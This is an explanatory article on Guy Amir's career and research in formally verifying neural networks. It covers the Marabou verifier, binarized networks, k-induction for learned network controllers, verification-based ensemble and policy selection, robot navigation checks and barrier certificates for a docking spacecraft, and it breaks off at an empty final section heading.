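# Guy Amir: career and research in formal verification

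## Hebrew University, Guy Katz's group and the Marabou verifier, 2017 to 2021

Guy Amir is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement on every allowed input, whereas testing checks only a sample. Amir's doctoral research at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem was on neural networks. Amir is now a postdoctoral researcher with Nate Foster at Cornell University, working at the intersection of verification with programming languages and computer networks.

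All of Amir's degrees are from the Hebrew University: a B.Sc. in computational biology and computer science (2017–2020), an M.Sc. in computer science (2020–2021) and a doctorate under Guy Katz, begun in 2021. Some of Amir's early work was outside verification. In 2021 Amir was first author of a study of how people use workstations with several monitors, and a co-inventor on two provisional patent applications at Microsoft, one of them about training neural networks for quantization (storing numbers with few bits).

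Katz received a doctorate from the Weizmann Institute in 2015, worked as a postdoctoral researcher with Clark Barrett at Stanford University in 2016 and 2017, and joined the Hebrew University in 2018. Katz's group there develops methods for proving that systems with machine-learned parts behave correctly. Its main tool, the open-source verifier Marabou, grew out of Katz's work at Stanford. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm for verifying neural networks, and *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Marabou as its successor. Amir's first verification paper, written during the master's degree, extended Marabou and began a collaboration with Barrett's group that later included work on aircraft controllers.

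### How a verifier such as Marabou works

A neural network verifier takes a trained network f and a property, and returns a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. The property usually has two parts, a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q that the outputs must meet. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) formulates the task as deciding whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x. A counterexample is an x for which P(x) holds but Q(f(x)) does not. The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, such as distance and relative speed, and picks one of five advisories. One of the properties forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

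Each neuron in a network forms a weighted sum of values from the layer before, then applies a function to it. The weighted sums make up most of the computation and are linear constraints, which linear programming solves efficiently. The function makes verification harder. The common choice, ReLU, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is straight on either side of zero but bends there. A verifier can therefore treat each neuron as two cases, active (output equals input) and inactive (output is zero), and solve a linear program for each combination of cases. With n neurons there can be 2^n combinations.

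A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to see this at work. Let x lie in [0,1], let y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), and ask whether y can exceed 1. The cheapest method pushes intervals through the network. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. So does the second, which gives y ≤ 2 and leaves the question open. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic lets both neurons reach their maximum at once, and no single x does that. Now split on the sign of 2x − 1:

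- If 2x − 1 ≥ 0, the second ReLU is zero and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1 because x ≤ 1.
- If 2x − 1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU is zero and y = 1 − 2x, which is at most 1 because x ≥ 0.

Together, the two cases prove that y never exceeds 1. A single split was enough because the sign of one neuron's input determines the sign of the other's; otherwise, two neurons could have required four cases. If the question had been whether y can exceed 0.9, the first case would have produced the counterexample x = 1.

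Marabou automates this search. According to *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), the program first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints alone. If there are none, it closes that branch. If it finds some, it checks them against the activation functions. Values that pass are a counterexample. If they fail, the program splits the query into sub-queries and repeats the loop on each. The splits form a tree, and the property holds exactly when every leaf ends in a contradiction. The Reluplex algorithm tries to repair the values before splitting. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the input and one for the output, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function, and adjusts them step by step. It splits only if the adjustments fail to converge.

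Tighter bounds make more splits unnecessary. If a verifier can show that a neuron's input stays above zero, the neuron is always active and needs no case distinction. For neurons that remain undecided, the verifier can replace the bend with a straight-sided region. In the example, both ReLU inputs lie between −1 and 1, and over that range ReLU(b) never rises above the straight line (b + 1)/2. The first neuron is then at most x and the second at most 1 − x, so their sum is at most 1, which proves the property without a split. Bounds alone are seldom enough for larger networks, so a verifier has to use them to discard cases and then split to resolve the cases that remain.

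### Verifying binarized networks

Ordinary neural networks typically store each weight as a 32-bit number. A binarized network reduces weights and neuron outputs to one bit, +1 or −1, and can run up to 58 times faster in 32 times less memory, which makes it attractive for small devices. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) addressed the verification of these networks. Existing verifiers for them translated the whole network into a formula of Boolean logic, which works only if every component is binary, so designs that mix binarized and ordinary layers had no verifier. The paper appeared at the conference TACAS in 2021. Amir was first author, and his co-authors were Katz, Barrett and Haoze Wu, then Barrett's doctoral student. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, and SMT solvers, including Marabou, combine logical case analysis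 with arithmetic.

A binarized network consists of blocks with three layers: a weighted sum whose weights are all +1 or −1, a normalization layer that rescales the result, and a layer of sign neurons, which output −1 for negative inputs and +1 otherwise. The first two layers are linear. The sign function, like ReLU, has two linear pieces, though it jumps between them where ReLU bends, and the method relies on this similarity. The solver gives every sign neuron an input variable b and an output variable f. If the lower bound of b is at least zero, the solver sets f to 1, and if the upper bound is negative, it sets f to −1. If the current values of b and f disagree, it corrects f. When it has to split, it assumes b ≥ 0 and f = 1 in one branch, and b ≤ −ε and f = −1 in the other, where ε is a small positive constant. The solver handles linear constraints and ReLUs as before, so one query can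 combine sign neurons with other kinds. If ε is small enough, the solver's answers are correct and some sequence of steps always leads to an answer.

Splitting on every sign neuron would be too slow, and much of the paper is about avoiding it. One technique encloses the sign function in a trapezoid. If its input b lies between a negative l and a positive u, its output f lies between −1 and 1, below the line 1 − 2b/l and above the line 2b/u − 1. Amir and colleagues give the example of an input x in [−1,1] and the output y = sign(3x + 1) + sign(−4x + 2). Interval bounds show only that y ≥ −2. The trapezoids give y ≥ −8/9, which rules out −2 and leaves 0 and 2 as the only possible values.

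A second technique computes similar but looser bounds with less computation, so the solver can repeat it during the search. A third merges consecutive linear layers into one. The last is a rule for choosing where to split the problem when several processors share the work. It uses a measure called polarity, (u + l)/(u − l), where u and l are the upper and lower bounds on a neuron's input. Polarity is near zero when that range is balanced around zero. For the range from −10 to 10 it is 0. For −10 to 1 it is about −0.8, and a split there would probably give one processor a much easier job than the other. Marabou compares five candidate neurons from the early layers and splits on the one with the most balanced range.

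The team tested the method on two image classifiers, checking both for adversarial robustness, which requires that no change of at most δ to any pixel alter the predicted class. The first network was strictly binarized, with six binary blocks, and classified 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 90 percent accuracy. Out of 500 queries, 50 for each of ten values of δ, Marabou settled 458 within the limit of 5,000 seconds per query on eight cores. The polarity rule helped most. When Marabou instead used its default strategy, which halves the ranges of the inputs, it settled 218 queries. Without the merging of layers, it settled 436. It settled slightly more queries with either of the two bound-tightening techniques switched off, though each technique helped on some instances.

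The figure of 458 is subject to a qualification, because half of the queries must have a counterexample. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and five of the ten values of δ are 1 or larger, up to 15, which allows an image to turn into any other image, including a correctly recognized picture of a different digit. Those queries measure how well the solver searches and reveal little about the network's robustness.

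The second network was the more important test because the Boolean methods could not handle it. It followed XNOR-Net, a design that mixes binarized and ordinary parts, and classified pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. It was small, with two convolution blocks of three and two filters, and only 71 percent accurate. Here δ ran from 0.05 to 0.3, a more meaningful range. Of 300 queries, Marabou proved robustness in 138, found counterexamples in 65, and timed out after two hours in 97. Proofs took nine seconds on average and counterexamples about 22 minutes. Amir and colleagues thought the gap suggested that the search for counterexamples needed more work. To their knowledge, nobody had formally verified an XNOR-Net before. They left for future work a speed comparison between Marabou and the Boolean methods on networks that both can handle.

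### Amir's share in Marabou

Marabou predates Amir's involvement, and he is not among the 13 authors on the 2019 paper that introduced it. His contribution as first author is support for sign neurons, along with the related bounds and splitting rule. He and his three co-authors merged this code into the main Marabou repository, and the command for adding a sign constraint still appears in Isac's tutorial of July 2026.

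*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), presented at the conference CAV, describes the verifier's second major version and lists Amir as the eighth of 17 authors. Such a system description combines several years of work by many people, and some of the system's main parts come from papers that Amir did not write. For example, the module that produces proofs goes back to a 2022 paper by Omri Isac, Barrett, Min Zhang and Katz.

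Marabou 2.0 replaced Reluplex as the default search procedure with DeepSoI, which adds up how far the current values violate the activation functions and tries to bring that total to zero. A new component keeps track of the network's layers and tightens bounds each time the search reaches a new state. Version 2.0 handles more than ten types of non-linear function, up from two (ReLU and maximum) in the early Marabou. On 745 queries from four applications, it was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

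Proof production matters because a verifier is itself a program and can have bugs. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that a rival team found such a fault in 2024. Marabou's competition version could report that no counterexample existed on one set of benchmarks where some were expected. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but without a proof, users have to trust a verifier's report that none exists. Marabou 2.0 can support such a report with a certificate that a separate, simpler program checks. For the ACAS Xu networks, it produced certificates on 113 of 180 benchmarks. Certificates do not resolve the problem of rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include Katz, Isac and Wu, note that verifiers reason about real numbers, whereas training uses rounded floating-point numbers,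 so a proof may cover an idealized version of the network.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition since 2020, is the usual way to compare verifiers. In 2023 Marabou came second overall and first among tools that ran on ordinary processors. In 2024 Wu, Barrett and Katz entered it, and it came third of eight. It was not among the seven tools ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) or the 13 ranked in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

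Marabou therefore can't be compared directly with the current leaders, but the field appears to be moving toward graphics processors. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track by computing bounds on graphics processors and splitting problems where necessary. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The tool nnenum, which runs on ordinary processors and finished one place behind Marabou in 2024, came eleventh. In 2024, Wu and colleagues listed support for graphics processors as a goal for Marabou. The contest still includes a benchmark that Marabou's team contributed. The 2026 set also includes traffic-sign classifiers with sign neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters, far larger than the networks in Amir's paper.

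### The limit on network size

A standing objection to exact verification is that it works only for small networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues gave this objection theoretical support by proving that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. But they argued that the worst case is a poor guide to practice. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, yet Reluplex proved several properties of them because most of the ReLUs never needed a split. Earlier specialized tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Isac argues much the same in 2026, saying that an exponential search tree may be unavoidable in principle but good heuristics and bounds keep it manageable. Isac adds that some of these shortcuts give up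 completeness to handle larger networks, so the verifier may fail to reach an answer.

Later results partly support the developers. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so size alone no longer determines whether a network can be verified. Verification time depends mainly on how many neurons the bounds leave undecided, which varies with the network and with the size of the input region the property covers. Hard cases remain common even under favorable conditions. For one 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen took six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them certifiably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It left 2,994 unanswered, including 14 percent of the queries for one network. Kaulen calls complete verification a growing bottleneck for the field. These networks classify small images,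 with accuracies from 41 to 85 percent, so the objection remains a serious one for the large models in everyday use.

Marabou's developers have kept working to reduce the size of the search tree. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), Marabou records combinations of neuron cases that lead to a contradiction and skips them in later, related queries. This helps most when an application requires many similar queries about one network. The size limit also matters less for networks that steer a device using a few measurements, as those of ACAS Xu do. Amir turned to learned controllers in 2021, working with Michael Schapira.

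## Verifying learned controllers with Michael Schapira, 2021 to 2024

Michael Schapira is a professor at the Hebrew University who works on computer networking. In 2019 he co-wrote the paper that introduced Aurora, a neural network for congestion control, the task of deciding how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Sending too fast delays or loses packets of data, and sending too slowly leaves capacity unused. Human experts traditionally write the rules for such systems, but Aurora learned its policy, the mapping from what it observes to its next action, through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose actions by trial and reward.

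These learned controllers made a good test case for verification. They are small. The version of Aurora that Amir first studied has 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 48 neurons. Their inputs are measurements such as delay and packet loss, so an engineer can state a requirement as a condition on them, which is hard to do with the pixels of an image. Aurora's designers also trained it only on synthetic data, although they intended it for all kinds of real internet links. Amir was first author of three conference papers with Katz and Schapira, two about controllers and one about image classifiers.

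### Proving properties over unlimited steps

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per image, a policy acts repeatedly, and its actions affect what it observes next. When Aurora raises its rate on a nearly full link, packets get lost, and those losses appear in its next input. A requirement may therefore fail only after a series of decisions that each look reasonable. The environment can respond to each decision in many ways, and the run may never end.

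*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, including Katz and Schapira, 2021) presented whiRL, a tool for verifying such systems. It used bounded model checking, which searches for violations within a fixed number of steps, k. The tool describes the controller and its environment as a set of states, with a rule for which state can follow which. For Aurora, a state holds the measurements from the last ten steps. A query about k steps contains k copies of the neural network, chained so that each copy's input is a possible successor of the previous copy's input. Each step drops the oldest measurements and adds new ones, so consecutive inputs must contain the same measurements for the nine steps they share. Marabou then searches for values that satisfy the whole chain and end in a violation. If it finds none, the controller is safe for k steps, but longer runs remain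 unchecked.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) introduced a second version, whiRL 2.0, that removed this limit. Its main addition was k-induction, which doesn't require a chain to begin in one of the system's initial states. Suppose the controller must never enter a bad state. Any run that enters one after more than k steps must end with k steps leading into it. If Marabou shows that no such sequence exists from any starting state, no run can enter a bad state after more than k steps. Bounded model checking covers runs that would enter one sooner. Together, the two checks prove the property for runs of any length.

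Liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, need a slightly different query. Marabou searches for k consecutive states in which the good thing does not happen. If no such sequence exists, the good thing happens at least once in every k consecutive states, however long the system runs.

A k-induction query can also be inconclusive, because the sequence of steps it finds may start from a state that the real system never reaches. The tool therefore searches for a violation within k steps, then attempts a proof with the same k, and adds one to k if neither succeeds. Each increase in k enlarges the query, and the running time can grow exponentially.

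The tool can also search for invariants, which here divide the states into two sets with no transition between them. If all initial states are in one set and all bad states are in the other, no run of any length can reach a bad state. No algorithm can find useful invariants in every case, so whiRL 2.0 uses built-in templates with an adjustable bound. The user specifies the output condition and marks the relevant inputs, which gives a candidate such as "under good conditions, Aurora never cuts its rate by b or more". A binary search then finds the tightest bound that Marabou can prove. The invariants that Amir and his co-authors report for Aurora are bounds of this kind on a single decision, and they hold throughout a run because they hold for every decision.

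### Results for three controllers

The team tested the tool on Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM, the three systems that Eliyahu and colleagues had used. Pensieve picks the resolution of each chunk of a streamed video, and DeepRM assigns processors and memory to jobs in a computing cluster.

| Controller | Requirement | Result | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | If conditions stay excellent, eventually speed up | Proved | k = 2, a few seconds |
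| Aurora | If conditions stay poor, eventually slow down | Proved | k = 5, about 4.5 hours |
| Aurora | Never slow down under excellent conditions | Refuted with whiRL 1.0; whiRL 2.0 bounds the slowdown | A few seconds |
| Pensieve | Raise the resolution when downloads go well | Refuted with whiRL 1.0 | – |
| Pensieve | Lower the resolution when downloads go badly | Proved under assumptions | k = 1, about 20 minutes |
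| DeepRM | Never favor waiting when all resources are free and small jobs fill the queue | Proved | A few seconds |
| DeepRM | Favor waiting when no resources are free | Refuted in every case covered | A few seconds |

The exact formulas are narrower than these descriptions. For Aurora, "poor conditions" means low delay combined with a sending rate at least twice the rate at which packets arrive. This happens on links with small buffers, which discard surplus packets, so the proof does not cover links where packets wait in a long queue. For Pensieve, the formula rules out only the highest resolution as the top choice. It also assumes that the eight most recent four-second chunks each took the same time to download, between 4 and 15 seconds.

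The earlier tool had found counterexamples in which DeepRM tried to schedule a job with no resources free, but these could have been rare exceptions. Amir and his co-authors proved that whenever the queue holds five identical jobs, DeepRM rates "schedule job 2" above "wait" at any level of resource use. The policy had learned a bias toward one position in the queue. This bias also explains why DeepRM meets the requirement about free resources, so meeting it is not evidence that DeepRM takes resources into account.

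The team also trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned about the same reward as the original, and searched for the levels of packet loss at which each copy failed to slow down. In some copies the failures depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent loss measurements, and in others on their absolute size. Policies that were equally good in training could thus behave very differently outside it. The next two papers used such differences between independently trained networks to choose among them.

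### Choosing networks that make different errors

An ensemble is a group of networks that classify an input jointly, usually by averaging their outputs. It helps only if its members err on different inputs. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022), Amir, Zelazny and colleagues used a verifier to find out how often two members can err together.

The method starts from images that every network labels correctly. For each image and each pair of networks, it joins the two networks side by side so that they receive the same input, then uses Marabou to search for a small change to the image that makes both wrong. The share of images for which such a change exists is the pair's mutual error score. A network's uniqueness score is one minus its average mutual error score with the other ensemble members. The procedure replaces a member with a low uniqueness score with a higher-scoring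 spare network, and repeats until no swap helps. Every swap reduces the number of shared errors around the chosen images, so the process must end, but there is no guarantee that shared errors also fall around other images.

Checking the networks in pairs kept the queries manageable. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, about 1 percent of queries on pairs timed out, compared with 35 percent of queries on a full ensemble of five, even with a 24-hour limit. Each network had only 30 hidden neurons.

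The team trained ten such networks and put five in an ensemble. The weakest member, N2, shared an error with another member in 93 of 800 queries that allowed changes of at most 0.02 per pixel. Its replacement, N9, did so in only 17. N2 had the highest accuracy of the original five, so accuracy alone would not have singled it out for replacement. The team then checked whether small changes to 200 random test images could make the whole ensemble err. The ensemble with N9 resisted such changes significantly more often, while its ordinary accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points. Deliberately bad swaps in another ensemble had the opposite effect. On the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, two successive swaps each improved robustness, except at one size of change, where timeouts distorted the result.

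Amir and his co-authors also tried gradient attacks, a much faster search method that follows the slope of the network's output toward an error. Across 108,000 searches on both datasets, Marabou found 49,978 shared errors and the best gradient attack found 27,703. Because the attack missed so many shared errors, it made the ensembles look more diverse than they were. For the first two MNIST ensembles, it gave average uniqueness scores of 83 and 93 percent, compared with 55 and 77 percent from verification.

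### Selecting policies that agree

When a controller faces unfamiliar conditions, there may be no correct answer to check it against. For example, nobody can list the best sending rate for every state of the internet. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), Amir and Osher Maayan, who contributed equally, and their colleagues proposed checking whether policies agree with one another instead. They assumed that successful policies are all alike, while each unsuccessful policy fails in its own way, and called this the "Karenina hypothesis" after the opening of Tolstoy's novel. If so, the policies that agree across a new range of inputs are probably the good ones.

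The procedure trains several networks that differ only in their random starting point and keeps those that perform well in training. The user then specifies the new range of inputs. For each pair of networks, the procedure searches that range for the largest distance between their outputs. It uses Marabou to check whether some input makes the outputs differ by at least α, then raises α if such an input exists and lowers it if not, repeating the check until it reaches a set precision. A network's disagreement score is the average of its maximum distances from the other networks. In each round, the procedure removes the 25 percent of networks with the highest scores and recalculates the scores of the rest. It stops when the remaining scores are nearly equal or after a set number of rounds.

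Take four invented policies whose maximum disagreements are AB 1, AC 2, BC 1, AD 9, BD 8 and CD 9. Their scores are:

- A: (1 + 2 + 9)/3 = 4
- B: (1 + 1 + 8)/3 ≈ 3.3
- C: (2 + 1 + 9)/3 = 4
- D: (9 + 8 + 9)/3 ≈ 8.7

The procedure drops D, which lowers the scores to 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C. It can stop there if the user counts these scores as nearly equal.

The team tried this on two standard exercises, Cartpole and Mountain Car, and on Aurora. In Cartpole, a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. It trained on a platform reaching 2.4 units to either side of the center and was then tested at positions as far out as 10. In Mountain Car, a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, and the test used a more distant goal and an unfavorable start. Aurora trained with initial sending rates of 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity and was then tested at rates of up to 8 times capacity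 on links with small buffers. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), Amir, Maayan and colleagues also tested networks that learn to add two of ten input numbers. These networks trained on numbers between −10 and 10 and were tested on numbers between −1,000 and 1,000.

| Test | Candidates | Candidates that failed in the new range | Selected | Selected that failed |
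|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Aurora | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Addition | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The procedure removed every failing network, but also some good ones. For Aurora, the first four policies it removed were the four worst, and the best was among the three that remained. The selection also worked when the team drew test conditions from the same range with different probabilities, which was expected because the scores depend only on the range. In a second set of 16 Aurora policies, trained in longer episodes, five failed in the new range, and the procedure removed all five.

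The addition test was easier than it looks because the team chose as candidates only the five best and five worst performers in the new range from the 50 networks it had trained, leaving out the middling cases that are hardest to separate. For Cartpole and Mountain Car, the distance measure is narrower than a plain maximum. It compares two policies only on inputs where both push in the same direction and ignores those where one pushes left and the other right.

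Verification took a lot of computation but was feasible for networks of this size, most of which had two hidden layers with 32 and 16 neurons. Only 12 of about 84,000 queries timed out. The evidence is mixed on whether the selection needs such exact answers. When Amir and his co-authors replaced Marabou with gradient attacks, failing policies remained on Cartpole and Mountain Car under every removal rule they tried, but on Aurora, gradient attacks with the 25 percent rule left only good policies. On Cartpole, sampling 1,000 random inputs led to the same three policies as verification, but failing policies remained after sampling on Mountain Car and in one set of Aurora experiments.

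### Whether agreement indicates correctness

The verifier proves only that two policies act alike, not that either is right. Policies that ignored their inputs and always gave the same output would agree perfectly. The candidates also share a design, a training method and training data, so a gap in the data could cause all of them to fail in the same way. In Amir's own ensemble study, Marabou found a shared error in almost half of its searches. Those searches looked for the worst case and counted an error as shared even if the two networks gave different wrong answers, but the result does show that independent training is a weak safeguard against joint failure.

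*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) makes the logical gap precise. Two classifiers that each err on a fraction ε of inputs can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs, if their errors coincide, to 2ε of them. Yet in the paper's experiments, the rate of disagreement on fresh, unlabeled data accurately predicted the error rate, even for small differences between networks. This gives the hypothesis some independent support, although the experiments measured how often classifiers disagree, whereas Amir's score uses the largest disagreement anywhere in a range.

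Amir and his co-authors present the procedure as a heuristic and support it with experiments. Among the networks the procedure removed, they compared pairs of good networks with pairs of bad ones. The good pairs disagreed less in every benchmark, by 21 to 63 percent. On Cartpole, the average maximum disagreement was 4 for good pairs and 8.4 for bad pairs. The disagreement among bad policies helps to explain why the method worked on Cartpole and Aurora even though most candidates were bad.

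Twelve of the 16 Mountain Car policies were good, which might have made success easy, so the team also tested smaller pools with a lower share of good policies. With four good and four bad policies, the 25 percent rule left at least one bad policy in 372 of 495 pools, but the chance that a randomly chosen remaining policy was good rose from 50 to 74 percent. With two good and four bad, it rose from 33 to 54 percent. A rule that cuts at the largest gap between neighboring scores did better, raising the chances to 87 and 63 percent. Selection by agreement improves the odds, but when good policies are scarce, a user still needs another way to check those that remain. For robots, which Amir began to study in 2022, policies can be checked against explicit requirements such as avoiding collisions.

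## Checking robots and aerospace controllers, 2022 to 2026

Amir's work on robots came out of a collaboration with Alessandro Farinelli's group at the University of Verona, which trains robot controllers with deep reinforcement learning. In 2021, Davide Corsi, then a member of that group, published a method for verifying such controllers. His research visit to the Hebrew University led to two joint papers in 2022. One, *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022), appeared at TACAS in 2023, with Amir and Corsi as equal first authors.

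### Selecting a policy for a robot

The robot was a Turtlebot 3, a research platform less than 20 centimeters long, wide and high. It had to reach a target in an unfamiliar arena without a map. Seven laser sensors, spaced 30 degrees apart across the half-circle in front of the robot, each measured the distance to the nearest obstacle, up to one meter away. The policy network received these seven readings along with the distance and angle to the target. It had two hidden layers of 16 neurons and three outputs, which corresponded to moving forward 5 centimeters, turning left 30 degrees and turning right 30 degrees.

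The team trained policies in simulation with three standard algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the long-term reward of each action, Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, and PPO combines the two approaches and limits how much the policy changes at each update. Each algorithm produced 260 policies, with five different training lengths for each of 52 random seeds. All 780 policies succeeded in at least 96 percent of their training runs, so their scores were no basis for choosing among them.

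Amir and his co-authors then checked six properties, three of which concern collisions. The robot must not move forward if an obstacle is within 18.5 centimeters straight ahead and every other sensor shows at least 20 centimeters of free space. The other two collision properties require the same for an obstacle slightly to the left or right. The last three properties rule out endless loops in which the robot keeps turning left, keeps turning right, or alternates between the two. The policies are deterministic, so a robot that returns to the same readings without having moved will repeat its turns forever.

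To check for loops, the team chained copies of the network, as in Amir's work with Schapira. They used two copies for alternating turns and 12 for a full circle. The team made these queries easier by matching the angle between sensors to the turning angle. After a right turn, six of the seven sensors read what their right-hand neighbors read before, so only one reading is new.

The table shows how many policies violated each property. Some of the 12-step queries timed out at the 12-hour limit, so the last two rows count only policies for which Marabou returned an answer.

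| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 of 260 | 254 of 260 | 197 of 260 |
| Collision to the left | 259 of 260 | 255 of 260 | 196 of 260 |
| Collision to the right | 258 of 260 | 252 of 260 | 207 of 260 |
| Endless alternating turns | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 259 |
| Endless left turn | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Endless right turn | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

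752 policies could collide, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. Both policies that passed were trained with PPO. To choose between them, the team used a binary search to find how close an obstacle ahead could be before each policy stopped moving forward, a measure they called bravery. One policy would advance with an obstacle just over 0.42 meters away, while the other needed 0.88 meters. The braver policy is preferable because it tends to take shorter routes.

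A policy that passed these checks may still drive into an obstacle, because the robot takes the action with the highest output however small its lead, while the queries counted a violation only if the wrong action led by a clear margin. For collisions, that margin was larger than 75 percent of the gaps between the highest and second-highest outputs in ordinary runs. This made the comparison between algorithms fairer, since their outputs have different scales.

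The results also showed that longer training can make a policy worse. For the two full-circle properties, Amir and colleagues counted the cases where one policy satisfied a property but a policy trained longer from the same seed violated it. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. They also compared Marabou with a gradient attack. Marabou found 2,126 collision violations and the attack found 1,421. The attack started from a single point in each query, so more starting points might have narrowed the gap.

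Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) introduced the Adversarial Rate in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to measure how common adversarial inputs are, which a list of violations does not show. Adversarial inputs are slightly changed inputs that make a policy act wrongly. The measure extends the Violation Rate from Corsi's earlier tool ProVe, which estimates the share of an input region where a policy breaks a requirement. The location of adversarial inputs also matters. If they are clustered, an engineer can guard that region with little effect on performance, but scattered inputs need broader protection.

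### Barrier certificates for a docking spacecraft

Chaining copies of a network becomes impractical when a task takes many steps. Udayan Mandal of Stanford, Amir and colleagues faced this problem in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), which studied a spacecraft that had to dock with another. Mandal was first author and Amir second, and the team included Barrett, Katz and researchers at GE Aerospace Research. The network controlled the spacecraft's thrust in two directions. The spacecraft had to reach a square 0.7 meters wide around its target while keeping its speed below about 0.2 + 0.002d meters per second at a distance of d meters.

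In simulation, even the fastest controllers took about 50 steps to dock. Most docked almost every time, but the speed limit was harder to learn. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons stayed within the limit in 5 percent of runs, while one with two hidden layers of 64 neurons did so in every run.

The team therefore used a barrier certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state of the system. In the version they used, there must be constants α > β and ε > 0 such that:

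- V is at most β in every initial state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the controller's next step lowers V by at least ε.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.

A run starts with V at or below β, and V falls at each step until the run reaches the goal, so the run cannot enter an unsafe state on the way. V also has a lower bound, so it cannot fall forever and the run must eventually reach the goal. Control theorists call a function used for the first argument a barrier function and one used for the second a Lyapunov function.

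Suppose a controller halves a system's distance from zero at every step. The system starts at most 2 away and must come within 0.5, and distances of 3 or more are unsafe. Let V be the distance, with β = 2, α = 3 and ε = 0.25. The first and third conditions hold immediately. The second holds because any distance above 0.5 shrinks by more than 0.25 in one step. These three checks prove that every run reaches the goal safely, without the need to follow any run.

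For the spacecraft, nobody knew a suitable V in advance, so the team trained a second neural network to serve as V, together with the controller:

1. Train both networks until the conditions hold on all sampled states.
2. Use Marabou to search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If Marabou finds one, add nearby states to the training data and train again.

The loop ends when Marabou proves the conditions or 12 hours have passed. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the certificate had two of 30 each.

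This basic method succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, for starting positions within 1 meter of the target in each direction. Mandal and colleagues improved it by fixing V in advance for all goal and unsafe states, so the third condition held automatically and training could focus on the other two. This version succeeded in all five attempts for starting positions within 2 meters and in two of five for 3 meters, but never for 4 or 5.

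To cover larger regions, the team trained a series of controllers. The first steers the craft to the target from nearby, and each later one steers it from farther away into the region the previous certificate covers. With five stages, the proof covered starting positions up to 11 meters away in each direction. All five attempts at the last stage succeeded. The shortest total time was 5.7 hours and the average was 7.7 hours, though both figures count only the fastest attempt at each earlier stage.

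The guarantee of arrival puts only a loose limit on how long the craft takes. The team set ε to one ten-millionth, so if V can fall by one unit before the craft docks, the conditions alone allow ten million steps. The region is also much smaller than in the original benchmark, where the craft starts up to 150 meters away.

In a companion paper from the same project, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), including a co-author from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tried to avoid certificates. They used k-induction, as Amir had for Aurora. To make the controller easier to verify, they cut its hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, switched to ReLU and rewarded more direct routes. They then used Marabou to prove that within some number of steps, either the craft's distance from the target or its speed must fall, with both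 measured as sums over the two directions. The proof covered positions up to 25 meters away in each direction, split into 71 regions, and needed between 1 and 12 steps.

It follows that the craft must at some point move closer to its target, but not that it docks. Proving that it docks would also require proving that the craft keeps getting closer, which Mandal and colleagues left for future work. They also described several failed attempts. In one, they divided the possible states into cells and tried to show that no path through the cells could loop, but they kept finding loops even with smaller cells.

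### Shields that replace unsafe actions

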